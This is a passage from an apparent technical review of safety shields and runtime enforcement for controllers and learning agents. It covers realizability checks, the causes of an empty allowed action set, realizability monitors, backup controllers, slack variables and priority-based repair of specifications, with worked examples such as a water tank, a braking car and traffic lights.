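The definition prevents this because it covers every observation and every shield state. An acceptable action leads to another violation-free history, so if every such history has an acceptable action, the agent will always have one. The solver can then look only one step ahead without trapping the agent. The water tank's rules fail this test if $H$ contains all violation-free histories, because one of them, "98 litres, valve open for two seconds", has no acceptable action. They pass if $H$ contains only the histories that can arise while the system stays in the winning region. A designer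 therefore has to compute that region first or add rules, such as "never open the valve above 93 litres", until looking one step ahead is enough.

### Realizability with real numbers

Kim and colleagues obtain the guarantee by checking that $\varphi$ is realizable. The check treats $o$ and $h$ as the environment's choices and $a$ as the agent's. If the check fails, the designer has to change something, such as the requirements, the model of the dynamics or the range of inputs the environment may produce.

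Ordinary LTL has only true-or-false facts, so Kim and colleagues use *LTL modulo theories*, in which the basic facts can be statements about numbers such as $v_1>2.5$. There are infinitely many numbers, but a formula compares them in only finitely many ways. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, exploit this with a *Boolean abstraction*. In their example, the environment picks an integer $x$ at each step, the system answers with an integer $y$, and two rules always apply:

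- If $x<10$, then $y>9$ at the next step.
- If $x\ge 10$, then $y\le x$ at the same step.

The formula contains the three comparisons $x<10$, $y>9$ and $y\le x$. The environment's number matters only because it determines which combinations of true and false the system can still choose for these comparisons.

| Environment picks | Combinations that the system can still choose |
|---|---|
| 8 or less | $y>9$ and $y>x$; $y\le 9$ and $y\le x$; $y\le 9$ and $y>x$ |
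| 9 | $y>9$ and $y>x$; $y\le 9$ and $y\le x$ |
| 10 or more | $y>9$ and $y\le x$; $y>9$ and $y>x$; $y\le 9$ and $y\le x$ |

The infinitely many integers fall into three classes. The abstraction replaces each class and each comparison with a true-or-false variable and adds a formula that records the table. An ordinary LTL synthesis tool can then solve the game, and the abstract formula is realizable exactly when the original is. In this example, both are realizable because the system can always output 10.

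If the first rule requires $y>10$ instead of $y>9$, an allowed action no longer always exists. The environment can pick 5 and then 10, and at the second step $y$ must be both above 10 and at most 10, which is impossible. The new formula is still satisfiable, for instance if the environment picks 20 forever and the system always answers 5. A solver running alongside the system would find an answer at every step until the environment picked a number below 10 and then 10, which might first happen long after deployment.

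Many rules for robots also involve the past. LTL modulo theories expresses these with an operator $\triangleleft$ that refers to a variable's previous value. For example, $\Box(x=\triangleleft a+\triangleleft x)$ describes an agent moving on a line, whose position $x$ is its previous position plus its previous action $a$. Formulas with $\triangleleft$ can accumulate unbounded memory, which makes realizability undecidable in general, so no procedure for checking it is certain to finish on every formula.

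Kim and colleagues get round this by looking forwards. Suppose that the agent must not return to any region of the line within $i$ steps of being there. This rule mentions only regions, so the exact position is unnecessary. They divide the line into finitely many regions $r$ and replace the equation with

$$\Box\bigwedge_{r}\big((x+a)\in r\ \rightarrow\ \bigcirc(x\in r)\big).$$

If the current position plus the action falls in region $r$, the agent will be in $r$ at the next step, so the formula can be rewritten without $\triangleleft$. Kim and colleagues call the formulas that permit this rewriting the *anticipation fragment* and prove that realizability is decidable for all of them. A formula belongs to the fragment if the current values fully determine every next-step environment value it depends on.

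This condition excludes many disturbances. For example, if wind can shift the agent by 0.1, then near a boundary $x+a$ does not determine the next region. The rewriting also discards the agent's exact position, because the new formula lets the environment put the agent anywhere in the correct region. A positive result therefore also holds for the original system, but a negative one may not.

The check also does not establish whether the formula expresses what its designer meant. Kim and colleagues illustrate their notation with an agent whose position should never go below zero, encoded as $[x<1]\rightarrow\neg[a<-1]$. This rule is easy to realize, but it permits the action −1 at position 0.5, which takes the agent to −0.5. The correct condition is $x+a\ge 0$. They describe the example as highly simplified, but a realizability check would also miss this mistake in a real specification.

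### A robot without a map

In the main experiment, a robot has to reach a target in an unknown environment. Each episode places the robot, the target and the obstacles at random. The robot knows its own position, its orientation and the target's location. It has no map and detects obstacles only through a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances in a fixed set of directions. The policy, trained with proximal policy optimization, chooses a forward speed and a turning speed.

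Without a shield, the trained robot reached its target in 98.1 percent of episodes and collided in 1.2 percent. The collision rate did not settle at zero during training. More training may reduce the rate, but it would not prove that the next episode is safe.

Kim and colleagues report that the shield made the robot safe with minimal impact on its performance and did not reduce the policy's success rate. They attribute the small impact to the shield replacing an unsafe action with the closest safe one, and to its enforcing a rule against loops as well as the rule against collisions. The rule against loops is meant to improve the success rate, presumably because a robot that is only prevented from hitting an obstacle can spend the whole episode going back and forth in front of it. They also tested the method on several agents that share a continuous two-dimensional space.

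Checking the whole specification is worthwhile because the two rules can conflict even though each is realizable by itself, and separate checks would miss this. A robot that can stop at once can always avoid a stationary obstacle by standing still. But the rule against loops, in the form given above for the agent on a line, forbids standing still, because the agent would be in the same region at the next step. In a dead end, a robot under both rules may be unable to go forwards without a collision and unable to stay or turn back without breaking the rule against loops. If the check reveals this conflict, the designer can shorten the period $i$ or drop the rule against loops in tight spaces.

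The proof covers the robot only as the specification describes it. An object thin enough to fit between two laser beams does not appear in any observation, so no formula about the lidar readings can rule out hitting it. The check also becomes harder as specifications grow, and Kim and colleagues name the exponential growth in the number and complexity of the requirements as the main challenge for the solver.

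## What an empty allowed set proves

The allowed set can be empty at runtime even if the specification passed every check before deployment. What an empty set proves depends on how the enforcer computed it.

### When an empty set cannot occur

For a safety rule, four conditions together rule out an empty set:

- The enforcer uses the exact winning region $W$.
- The model is correct, so that every state that can really follow $x$ under $u$ is in $\mathsf{Post}(x,u)$.
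- The system starts in $W$.
- It takes only actions from the allowed set.

The allowed set is never empty inside $W$, and under these conditions the system never leaves $W$. Alshiekh and colleagues use this argument to prove that their shield cannot deadlock. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns this conclusion into a definition for models with uncertain transition probabilities, where a shield is realizable if, after any compliant behaviour so far, some continuation complies under every adversary.

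An empty set therefore proves that at least one of the four conditions failed. An environment that behaves as modelled can't be the cause, because $\mathsf{Post}$ already includes all its moves. For example, the fourth condition fails if a technician opens the water tank's valve by hand at 94 litres, one litre above the shield's limit. A second later the level may be 96, and the shield's table has no allowed action for 96 litres with the valve open for one second.

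Even when the set is empty, the tank may not overflow. The set is empty because the level could rise by 2 litres in each of the next two seconds. If it rises by at most 1 litre in the next second, the tank will be at 96 or 97 litres with the valve open for two seconds, where the table allows "open" again. So a system can return to the winning region by luck, even from a state where no action guarantees the rule.

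### Sets that are too small or too large

Few enforcers for continuous systems compute the set of allowed actions exactly. Let $A^*$ be the set of actions after which the agent can still guarantee the specification, and let $\hat A$ be the set that the enforcer computes.

- If $\hat A\subseteq A^*$, every action in $\hat A$ is correct, but an empty $\hat A$ proves nothing about $A^*$.
- If $\hat A\supseteq A^*$, some actions in $\hat A$ may be wrong, but an empty $\hat A$ proves that $A^*$ is empty too.

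So the under-approximations that make an enforcer safe to follow also mean that an empty allowed set doesn't prove the task is impossible. Gao and colleagues' vehicle starts at position 0.5, and the reachability iteration takes 77 rounds before the set for "reach the target" includes that position. If an engineer stops after 70 rounds, the set begins at position 12. No input takes the vehicle that far in one step, so the allowed set is empty even though the vehicle could reach the target, which seven more rounds would have certified.

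Testing a short list of candidates has a similar effect. At one corner of the double integrator's target region, the allowed inputs make up only an eighth of the full range. A controller that tests ten inputs drawn at random from the full range has a 26 percent chance of finding no allowed input. With fifty inputs, the chance is about 0.1 percent. Alshiekh and colleagues' post-shield avoids this mistake because it chooses an action outside the agent's ranked list if every listed action is unsafe.

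Numerical error can make the allowed set empty when the specification can still be met. For example, the vehicle that must reach a depot within 5 seconds can approach at no more than 2 metres per second. At 10 metres, its value function $V$ is exactly 0 and the only allowed input is −2. If the solver returns 0.001 instead, the condition becomes $u\le -2.01$ and the set is empty, although the vehicle can arrive on time. An error in the other direction would hide a real conflict by leaving the set nonempty.

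For the half-spaces that Jiang and colleagues compute, the excess $a-\sum_i m_i|b_i|$, where $m_i$ is the limit on input $i$, measures how far the condition is from being satisfiable. The excess is 0.001 in the example. If it is smaller than the solver's error, the empty set is not good evidence that the condition is unsatisfiable.

The intersection of separately computed sets can contain actions that don't guarantee all the requirements together. If the separate sets are exact and their intersection is empty, no action guarantees all the requirements, but this proof comes after the mistake. In the five-state example, the agent chose the wrong action one step earlier, when the intersection still contained it. To find such a mistake, an engineer has to go back through the run and recompute the earlier sets for all the requirements jointly.

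The solver in Kim and colleagues' shield has the same weakness if nobody has checked realizability first.

### The tree and the formula

Temporal logic trees need separate treatment because they can err in both directions. Gao and colleagues distinguish two problems. One is to find inputs under which the run satisfies the *formula*. The other is to find inputs under which the run satisfies the *tree* built from it. Their algorithm works on the second problem, and they interpret its output "NExis" as proof that this problem has no solution. The first may still have one, because the tree can exclude runs that satisfy the formula. (With a disturbance, even the statement about the tree is slightly too strong, since an input that guarantees nothing may still turn out well.)

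The algorithm can return an empty set even for a task that cannot fail. In the example where the wind carries the agent either to A or to B, this happens at the first step if the formula is $\Diamond A\vee\Diamond B$, because the starting state is in neither reachable set. Rewriting the formula as $\Diamond(A\vee B)$ solves the problem, because the agent can guarantee reaching the union of A and B.

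Gao and colleagues acknowledge the general point in a remark. If some policy satisfies the tree, the starting state must lie in the root set. But membership is neither necessary (as the wind example shows) nor sufficient (as leaking corners show) for some policy to satisfy the formula.

The same remark leads to a test that can prove a task impossible. The test treats the agent's choices as part of the environment's uncertainty and builds an *existential* tree, whose root contains every state from which at least one run satisfies the formula. If the starting state is outside that root, no policy can succeed, even if the environment behaves favorably. The test will miss many hopeless cases. For example, it doesn't rule out success for the delivery drone in cell 4A, because the wind might stay calm.

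Gao and colleagues' second remark, that a policy satisfying the tree can exist only if the set is non-empty at every step, goes too far. If it were true, an empty set at any step would prove that the task had been infeasible from the start. The five-state example is again a counterexample, because a satisfying policy exists and the set becomes empty only because the agent departed from it. An empty set is evidence about what the agent can do after its actual history, but it doesn't settle what the agent could have done at the beginning.

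### An obstacle at 30 metres

The set can also become empty because the specification changed. Consider a car that travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2b}=\frac{20^2}{2\cdot 5}=40\text{ metres}.$$

The car's sensors detect a stationary obstacle 30 metres ahead, and the controller adds the rule "never touch the obstacle". No input satisfies the new rule, so the allowed set is empty immediately. Even under full braking, the car travels $20t-2.5t^2$ metres in $t$ seconds, so it hits the obstacle at $t=2$, still moving at 10 metres per second.

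| Response | Time to impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| No braking | 1.5 s | 20 m/s |
| Half braking | 1.7 s | 15.8 m/s |
| Full braking | 2 s | 10 m/s |

None of the three responses is allowed, but full braking halves the impact speed, which cuts the kinetic energy to a quarter. The empty set doesn't show this difference, so a fallback needs another way to rank the actions.

The model has no disturbance and the calculation is exact, so the empty set proves that the car can't avoid the obstacle. It doesn't prove that the controller broke an earlier rule, since driving at 20 metres per second was allowed under the old specification. The obstacle was there all along, though, and the car passed the 40-metre mark half a second before the sensors detected the obstacle. During that half second, the collision was already unavoidable even though the allowed set was not yet empty.

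A designer can prevent this by assuming that an obstacle may appear at the edge of the sensors' range at any time. The car must then always be able to stop within 30 metres, which limits its speed to $\sqrt{2\cdot5\cdot30}\approx 17.3$ metres per second. If the controller needs up to half a second to react, the condition is $0.5v+v^2/10\le 30$, and the limit falls to 15 metres per second.

### Monitoring the loss of realizability

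In the braking example, the allowed set becomes empty two seconds before the car hits the obstacle. A monitor that reports only violations would raise its alarm at the collision. Even a monitor that detects unavoidable violations may be just as late if it has no model of the car, because it treats every sequence of future states as possible, including those in which the car stops dead between one measurement and the next.

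Han, Li and Yin (2025), in *Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems*, build a monitor for signal temporal logic formulas that takes into account the dynamics of systems $x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k)$ without disturbance. After each measurement, it returns "feasible" if some sequence of inputs can still satisfy the formula and "violated" if none can. They give the example of a car approaching an obstacle too fast, which can no longer satisfy the formula even though nothing has visibly gone wrong yet.

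The method builds on *Model Predictive Monitoring of Dynamical Systems for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022), which computes *feasible sets* before the run. A feasible set contains the states from which the system can still satisfy a formula. The earlier algorithms could not handle nested operators such as "eventually always stay in a region". With nesting, one basic requirement may apply at many times, so Han and colleagues record whether the run has satisfied, violated or not yet decided each requirement at each relevant time. The monitor combines this record with the precomputed sets.

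They prove that the monitor gives no false alarms and misses no violations. For a system without disturbance, it therefore reports "violated" precisely when an exact allowed set would become empty. The result covers only formulas in which "not" applies just to statements about a single moment and "or" doesn't join two temporal tasks.

When the environment has choices of its own, two verdicts are too few. Ehlers and Finkbeiner, in *Monitoring Realizability*, use four:

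| Status | Meaning | Exact allowed set |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled | Every continuation satisfies the formula | every action |
| Realizable | The system can enforce the formula | not empty |
| Unrealizable | The environment can force a violation, but some continuations still satisfy the formula | empty |
| Violation | No continuation satisfies the formula | empty |

(The last column follows from the definitions, if the exact allowed set contains the actions after which the system can still enforce the formula.)

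Their example is a car ignition controller that must eventually produce a spark after each ignition request. It has to charge a coil first, and it may start charging only when a request arrives. In their example run, the controller fails to charge the coil at the second request. The status changes from realizable to unrealizable, because if no further request comes, the controller can never charge the coil and produce the spark.

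At the third request the controller charges the coil, and the status returns to realizable. Later the controller produces a spark without having charged the coil, which is a violation. An ordinary monitor would report only this violation. If the third request had never come, the monitor would have reported nothing, because no finite run can show that the spark will never arrive.

In the ignition example, the loss of realizability proves that the controller is faulty, even though the run could recover. The specification was realizable at the start, and only the controller's moves can lead out of the winning region. For the same reason, an engineer who sees an empty set in a correctly modelled game should look for an earlier action that was not in the allowed set when the controller took it.

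Ehlers and Finkbeiner also measure urgency by whether the environment can force the violation in finite time. In their example, a pilot's flight control system has lost realizability. An emergency landing may be justified if the environment can force a violation in finite time, but if it needs infinite time, the pilot may do better to land normally and report the fault afterwards. The ignition controller is in the less urgent situation after its first mistake, because the environment can force a violation only by withholding requests forever.

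For safety rules, the round in which a state drops out of the winning-region computation gives a worst-case countdown to a violation. The tank at 98 litres with the valve open for two seconds drops out in round 1, and the tank at 96 litres with the valve open for one second drops out in round 2. An enforcer can store these numbers and report them with the empty set.

To monitor realizability for general LTL formulas, Ehlers and Finkbeiner turn the formula into an automaton, solve the resulting game and label each state with its status. They prove that building the monitor has the same doubly exponential worst-case complexity as LTL synthesis. No construction can have lower worst-case complexity, because the monitor's label for its initial state already shows whether the formula is realizable.

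### A wrong model can allow everything

So far, the danger has been an empty set that means less than it seems to. A wrong model can also have the opposite effect and keep the set full when it should be empty. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, let $Q$ be the states of the rule's automaton and $F$ those in which the rule is unbroken. Let $Q_M$ be the states of the abstraction and $F_M$ those in which the environment has behaved as modelled. The states that count as safe in the game are

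$$F^g=(F\times Q_M)\ \cup\ \big(Q\times(Q_M\setminus F_M)\big).$$

The second part contains every state in which the environment has departed from the abstraction, whether or not the rule is broken. In the tank's game they form a single "paradise state" $p$, from which the agent always wins. Whatever the agent observes or does there, the game stays in $p$, so $p$ belongs to the winning region $W$. The allowed set at $p$ is

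$$\{a\mid\delta(p,l,a)\in W\}=\{a\mid p\in W\},$$

which contains every action. After one observation that the abstraction rules out, the shield stops restricting the agent, and it never starts again.

The reason for this choice is that the environment in the game may pick any observation, including one that the abstraction rules out. If such an observation made the agent lose, the environment could win from every state, the winning region would be empty, and no shield would exist. Alshiekh and colleagues guarantee correct behaviour only in environments that conform to the abstraction. A shield that allows everything after the abstraction has failed is therefore consistent with their theorem, even if the agent then breaks the rule.

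Suppose the tank's inlet delivers 3 litres per second instead of the modelled maximum of 2. The agent opens the valve at 93 litres, which the shield allows, and a second later the level is 96. According to the abstraction, it could be at most 95, so the shield enters the paradise state and allows the agent to keep the valve open at any level, including 99.

An enforcer that looked up the measured level in the table would find an empty set at this point, because 96 litres with the valve open for one second is a losing state. So the same fault can produce a full set in one design and an empty set in another. The fault may also have no visible effect. For example, if the agent had opened the valve at 50 litres, the level would have risen to 53, where the table still has an allowed action.

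The model therefore needs its own monitor. The simplest one checks after every step whether

$$x_{k+1}\in\mathsf{Post}(x_k,u_k).$$

In the tank, this test fails at 96 litres, which leaves more than a second to close the valve before the water reaches 100 litres. In Alshiekh and colleagues' shield, the designer can get the same alarm by watching for the paradise state. However, the test detects a deviation only after it has happened, and the first deviation may already break the rule. Passing the test also shows only that the model has been right so far.

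Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, use tools that check actions separately from the model. Their example of a check on actions is a car at position $p>0$ that must never reach zero and can choose its velocity $v$ freely. The controller runs at least once every $T$ seconds, so a velocity is acceptable if $p+Tv>0$. With $p=3$ metres and $T=0.5$ seconds, −5 metres per second passes, since the car will still be at 0.5 metres when the controller runs again. But if the controller runs late, after 0.7 seconds, the car will already be at −0.5 metres. The action passed its check, so only a check on the model can detect that the timing assumption failed.

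One shielding method tests the safety of actions only while the environment behaves as modelled. Outside the model it has no proof to apply, so the agent acts unchecked. Prebet and colleagues found a significant gap between the written specification of a public case study on motorway driving and the simulator supplied with it. A proof about the specification doesn't carry over to the simulator where the two differ.

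More recent work builds the assumption into the method. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) guarantees safety only in environments that conform to the shield's assumptions, which it calls *compatible*. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that detects violated assumptions during the run, changes the specification and synthesises a new shield. It uses GR(1), a restricted form of LTL in which the designer lists assumptions about the environment separately from the system's guarantees. The method also produces a readable explanation of which assumption or guarantee it weakened. If it weakened a guarantee, the allowed set may be non-empty again only because the specification now requires less.

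### Telling the causes apart

An engineer can tell most causes of an empty allowed set apart by checking a log of states, actions, allowed sets and changes to the specification. Several causes may apply at once. For example, a wrong model may cause the system to leave a region that was already too small.

| Cause | What the empty set shows | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Start outside the exact winning region | There was never a guarantee | The set is empty at the first step, and a more precise computation doesn't change this |
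| Action from outside the allowed set | The agent, or a person overriding it, gave up the guarantee | The log contains an action that was not in the set at that step |
| Wrong model | The guarantee did not apply to the real system | A measured state lies outside $\mathsf{Post}(x_k,u_k)$; the set may also be full instead of empty |
| Worst-case model | No action guarantees success, but some may succeed | Some action has at least one successor from which the agent can still guarantee the rule |
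| Under-approximated set | The certificate ran out; the task may still be possible | More iterations or a finer grid make the set non-empty |
| Tree stricter than the formula | The method found no guarantee for the tree; the formula may still be achievable | An equivalent formula gives a non-empty set, confirmed by a joint computation |
| Separately computed requirements | If the separate sets are exact, no action guarantees all the requirements | Each set is non-empty by itself; a joint computation rules out an earlier action |
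| Specification changed during the run | If the new set is exact, no action guarantees the new rule from the current state | The old specification still gives a non-empty set at the same state |
| Numerical error | The state is too close to the boundary for the solver to decide | The condition fails by less than the solver's error |
| Short candidate list | None of the tested actions is allowed | A search over the full range of actions finds one |

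## What a system can do when no action is allowed

Finding out why an allowed set is empty takes a log and some time, but a moving car cannot wait for the answer. Designers therefore decide in advance what the system will do, which they call its *fallback*. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, define one for robots whose planners propose 8 or 16 short action sequences at each step. A learned model ranks these candidates, and a shield with no learned parts removes every candidate that fails any of eight checks, such as those for collisions, joint limits and steep ground. If no candidate is left, the robot goes through four steps in order until one succeeds:

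1. **Stop.** It carries out a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified beforehand.
2. **Recover.** It reverses along its recent path to the last state that had an allowed candidate.
3. **Replan.** It asks the planners for more candidates, with more variety and a shorter horizon, and checks those.
4. **Escalate.** It asks a person to take over by remote control and saves its observations for later analysis.

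Zhong and colleagues assume that step 1, the stop, is always available because engineers verify it for every state in which the robot is meant to operate. Read literally, this assumption means the robot never reaches step 2. The order makes more sense if the stop is a pause and the other steps are ways of resuming the task.

The assumption also changes what an empty set means. A verified stop passes all eight checks, so it is an allowed action, and the set was empty only because the candidates did not include stopping. If the designers added it, the set would never be empty while the assumption held.

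One of the eight checks preserves the assumption from step to step by accepting an action only if the robot can still carry out the verified stop afterwards. But the check covers only hazards in the robot's model. Zhong and colleagues list hazards that it misses, including a transparent obstacle, a payload that lengthens the stopping distance, and a person who steps into the robot's path after the check. The same problem arises for the car that detects an obstacle 30 metres ahead but needs 40 metres to stop.

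Stopping first gives the robot time to evaluate more candidates, which makes it less likely to miss an allowed action. On the robot's own computer, the learned model takes 31 milliseconds per candidate, so evaluating 64 takes about two seconds. If the search finds an allowed action, the original guarantee still applies in full. The shield should also check any reversing manoeuvre, because something may have moved into the path behind the robot.

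### Backup controllers

A *backup controller* is a control law that engineers verify in advance and that takes over when the system cannot certify the proposed action. Braking to a standstill is the simplest example. An aeroplane can fly a holding pattern instead, since it cannot stop in the air.

The controller needs a base set $S_0$ in which it can keep the system safe forever. Let $\varphi_b(\tau,x)$ be the state that it reaches from $x$ after time $\tau$, and let $C$ be the set of states that satisfy the safety rule. The backup works from every state in

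$$S_b=\{x\mid \varphi_b(\tau,x)\in C \text{ for all } \tau\in[0,T],\ \text{and } \varphi_b(T,x)\in S_0\}.$$

At each step, the system predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to. If that state lies in $S_b$, the system takes the action. Otherwise, it follows the backup controller.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 50 metres from a stationary obstacle. It needs 40 metres to stop and makes a decision every 0.4 seconds. Keeping its speed for one more step uses 8 metres and leaves 42, which is enough to stop, so the system allows it. Another such step would leave only 34 metres, so the car brakes and stops 2 metres from the obstacle.

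The backup action is always allowed in $S_b$, so the allowed set is never empty there, but it may be much smaller than necessary. This car would brake even if it could easily steer round the obstacle.

A stored plan can serve the same purpose. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) describes a filter that stores a sequence of inputs leading the system into a set where it can remain safe. After one step, the remaining inputs, plus one more that keeps the system in this set, form another safe plan. The paper proves that if the filter doesn't have to intervene at the first step, the system is safe at every later step.

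In continuous time, the filter has to satisfy conditions for many moments of the backup trajectory at once. The minimum of the functions that express these conditions has kinks, which make it harder to prove that a suitable input exists. *Uniform Feasibility For Smoothed Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) replaces the minimum of $N$ functions with a smooth function that lies at most $\log N/\theta$ below it, where the designer chooses $\theta$. With 100 functions and $\theta=50$, the gap is at most about 0.09. The paper gives conditions under which the filter has a solution everywhere in the smoothed set, and engineers can check these conditions before deployment.

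*Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) lets the filter relax some of the conditions on the end of the backup trajectory, so that a solution exists at every state. Its safety theorem covers only a particular operating set. Outside that set, the filter still returns an input, but without a proof of safety.

### When the controller makes the error

The hardware shields that Bloem and colleagues introduced in 2015 always have a correct output available, because the specification is realizable. They intervene when the controller's output would leave the winning region, before an empty set can arise. The difficulty is handing control back soon after correcting an error. When an error occurs, a *k-stabilizing* shield may deviate from the controller's output for at most $k$ consecutive steps, including the step of the error.

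Suppose a faulty controller switches from green on the farm road directly to green on the highway. The shield could keep the farm road green, but if the controller kept showing green for the highway, the shield would have to correct it again. Showing red on both roads is better because the highway is allowed to turn green next. The shield then deviates for one step before passing the controller's output through again.

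To enforce the limit, the shield sets a counter to $k$ after an error and counts down. If a second error arrives while the counter is above 1, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, where it still enforces the safety rules but no longer limits its deviations. In the published construction, it never leaves this mode. The traffic lights would stay safe, but the controller's optimisation of traffic flow might be lost for good. Bloem and colleagues also describe a variant that resets the counter to $k$ at the second error. The shield then handles later errors normally, but a suitable shield is less likely to exist.

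For some specifications, no finite $k$ works. Suppose a controller must choose one of two modes at the start and keep it forever, but its first output fits neither. The shield has to pick a mode, and if the controller then follows the other one correctly, the shield must override it at every step because of that first error.

Bloem and colleagues tested nine sets of rules for a circuit that shares a chip's data bus among several components. Three sets needed $k=1$, three needed $k=2$, and for the other three the tool found no answer within an hour.

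### The least harmful action

If no backup covers the current state, the controller has to choose among actions that may all break the rule. The designer has to specify how to rank them, for example by the probability of a violation, the time until one, or its severity.

If the drone in cell 4A ranks its actions by probability of success, it moves north, because only that move can succeed. The car that is too close to stop brakes fully if it ranks its actions by impact speed. Different rankings can lead to different choices, since the action that delays a crash longest may not lead to the mildest one.

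None of these choices guarantees that the original rule holds, but some systems can guarantee a return to safety after a violation. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) provides such a guarantee for linear systems with convex constraints. If the safe set satisfies a robust invariance condition, the paper's filter drives the system back towards that set from outside it. The guarantee is asymptotic, so it sets no deadline for the return. It is useful only where a violation is survivable, such as a room getting too hot, and not where the damage is permanent, such as a drone crashing.

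### Slack variables

Many controllers find their next input by solving an optimisation problem, which has no solution if its constraints conflict. A *slack variable*, such as the $\varepsilon$ in the charging robot's controller, restores one by measuring how far a constraint has to give way. The constraint $f(u)\le 0$ becomes

$$f(u)\le s,\qquad s\ge 0,$$

and the optimiser pays a penalty for $s$.

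The vehicle that was 10.1 metres from its depot with 5 seconds left had to satisfy $0.3+0.1u\le 0$, which requires $u\le -3$, but $u$ could be no lower than −2. With slack, the best input is $u=-2$, with $s=0.1$. The result is reasonable, since the vehicle drives at full speed and is only 0.1 metres short at the deadline.

It is less sensible when goals conflict. The vehicle halfway between two goals, with just enough time left to reach one of them, needed $u\le -1$ for one goal and $u\ge 1$ for the other. If the penalty is the sum of the squared slacks, it is smallest at $u=0$. The vehicle then stands still and misses both goals, although it could have reached one.

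Slack can also cause violations that were avoidable. Suppose a driver asks for 2 metres per second towards an obstacle and the safety condition is $u\le 0$. The controller minimises

$$(u-2)^2+w\,s^2\quad\text{subject to } u\le s,\ s\ge 0.$$

The solution is $u=2/(1+w)$. Even with $w=9$, the vehicle moves forward at 0.2 metres per second, although it could have stopped. A larger weight reduces the violation but never removes it. With the linear penalty $w\,s$, by contrast, any $w\ge 4$ gives exactly $u=0$ here. It is safer to minimise the slack by itself first, then optimise everything else without increasing it.

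*Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (2025) adds slack to each safety constraint of a humanoid robot but not to the control limits, which the motors cannot exceed. The controller then finds inputs where the version without slack finds none, and the robot's safety in clutter improves. According to the paper, however, badly tuned weights can make the robot follow its reference motion even when this causes large safety violations, so the weights need tuning for each task.

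With a slack variable $s$, the controller always returns an input, but the proof that the rule holds no longer applies when $s>0$. Designers should therefore log every positive value of $s$, because otherwise they can't tell whether the controller is breaking its rules.

### Finding the requirements that conflict

Adding slack to every constraint makes it hard to tell which requirements caused the problem. In *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Ghosh, Sadigh and colleagues (2016) search for the conflict first. They translate the formula and the system's dynamics into linear constraints, some of which contain true-or-false variables. If the constraints have no solution, the solver returns an *irreducibly inconsistent system*, a set of constraints that cannot all hold but becomes solvable if any one is removed.

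For example, suppose that a speed $u$ must satisfy $u\ge 0$, $u\ge 3$ and $u\le 2$. The irreducible conflict consists of $u\ge 3$ and $u\le 2$, so changing $u\ge 0$ would not help. The method traces the conflicting constraints back to the formula, adds slack only to those, and minimises the total slack. If the problem still has no solution, the method looks for another conflict.

Ghosh and colleagues apply this to a car approaching a crossing from 1 metre south while another approaches from 1 metre west. Both start at rest, and the other car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. The two must never both be within half a metre of the centre, and the controlled car must accelerate at between 1.5 and 2.5 metres per second squared. At any acceleration in this range, the two cars' times near the centre overlap. The method offers two repairs:

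| Requirement to change | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden zone for the controlled car, south of the centre | 0.5 m | 0.24 m |
| Forbidden zone for the other car, east of the centre (same repair) | 0.5 m | 0.43 m |
| Alternative: lowest permitted acceleration | 1.5 m/s² | 0.68 m/s² |

By default, the algorithm chooses the smaller safety zone because that change has the smaller total slack. This compares a total in metres with a value in metres per second squared, so it does not show which change is safer. A user can choose the alternative, which makes the controlled car let the other car pass.

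The safety-zone repair also fails, because the solver checks positions only every 0.2 seconds. The cars satisfy the new rule at 1.0 and 1.2 seconds, but at 1.1 seconds the controlled car is 0.09 metres south of the centre and the other is 0.21 metres east of it, so both are inside even the smaller zone. This calculation does not support Ghosh and colleagues' conclusion that the cars will not collide. The slower acceleration almost removes the problem, leaving an overlap of about 0.01 seconds.

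A repair can also satisfy the specification by making its condition false. In another example, a car must drive at 0.5 metres per second or more if a rival's initial speed is at least 0.5. The rival starts at 0.55 and the car at rest, so the car fails immediately. If the weights favour changing the assumption, the method raises the threshold for the rival's speed to 0.56, so the requirement no longer applies. Delaying the requirement by 0.6 seconds would be a more useful repair, and the method can also find it.

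Diagnosis takes time. In a lane-change simulation, the problem became infeasible after 1.2 seconds of driving. The solver took 2 seconds, including 1.4 seconds spent finding the conflicts, with 39 constraints in all. The suggested repair was to raise the acceleration limit from 1 to 3.5 and the speed limit from 1 to 1.54. This helps if the limits were set for comfort, but not if they describe what the engine can do. Ghosh and colleagues intend the method mainly for debugging specifications at design time, and these figures support that choice.

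### Dropping requirements by priority

If the designer ranks the requirements beforehand, the system doesn't need to diagnose the conflict at run time. When no action satisfies all the requirements, the system drops the lowest-ranked one and looks up the allowed set for the rest, repeating this until it finds an action. With $n$ ranked requirements, it needs at most $n$ precomputed sets. Each set should be computed for its requirements jointly, because intersecting separately computed sets may leave in actions that lead to another conflict.

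In the water tank example, the system can prevent overflow by breaking one maintenance rule once. At 96 litres, when the valve has been open for one second, the full rules allow no action. The three-second rule only limits wear, so a sensible ranking puts it below the rule against overflow. With the three-second rule dropped, the system may close the valve at once. A second later, the shield's table has an allowed action again, and the full rules can resume.

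*Priority-driven Constraints Softening in Safe MPC for Perturbed Systems* (2025) applies priorities to controllers that plan several steps ahead. Its safety proof assumes a robust invariant set in which some input always satisfies the hard constraints, so softening the other constraints is enough to keep the problem solvable. A system that uses priorities therefore still needs a verified backup region.

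Designers can also write alternatives into the task itself. In robotics they often use *behavior trees*, whose Selector node tries its options from left to right and moves on when one fails. *Ternary Logic Encodings of Temporal Behavior Trees with Application to Control Synthesis* (Matheu, Baras and Belta, 2026) turns such trees into constraints for an optimiser. In its example, a robot must visit A and then B, stopping at the charger in between if its battery is below 80 percent. The charger route fully satisfies the specification, as does using the other passage in the car park when one is blocked.

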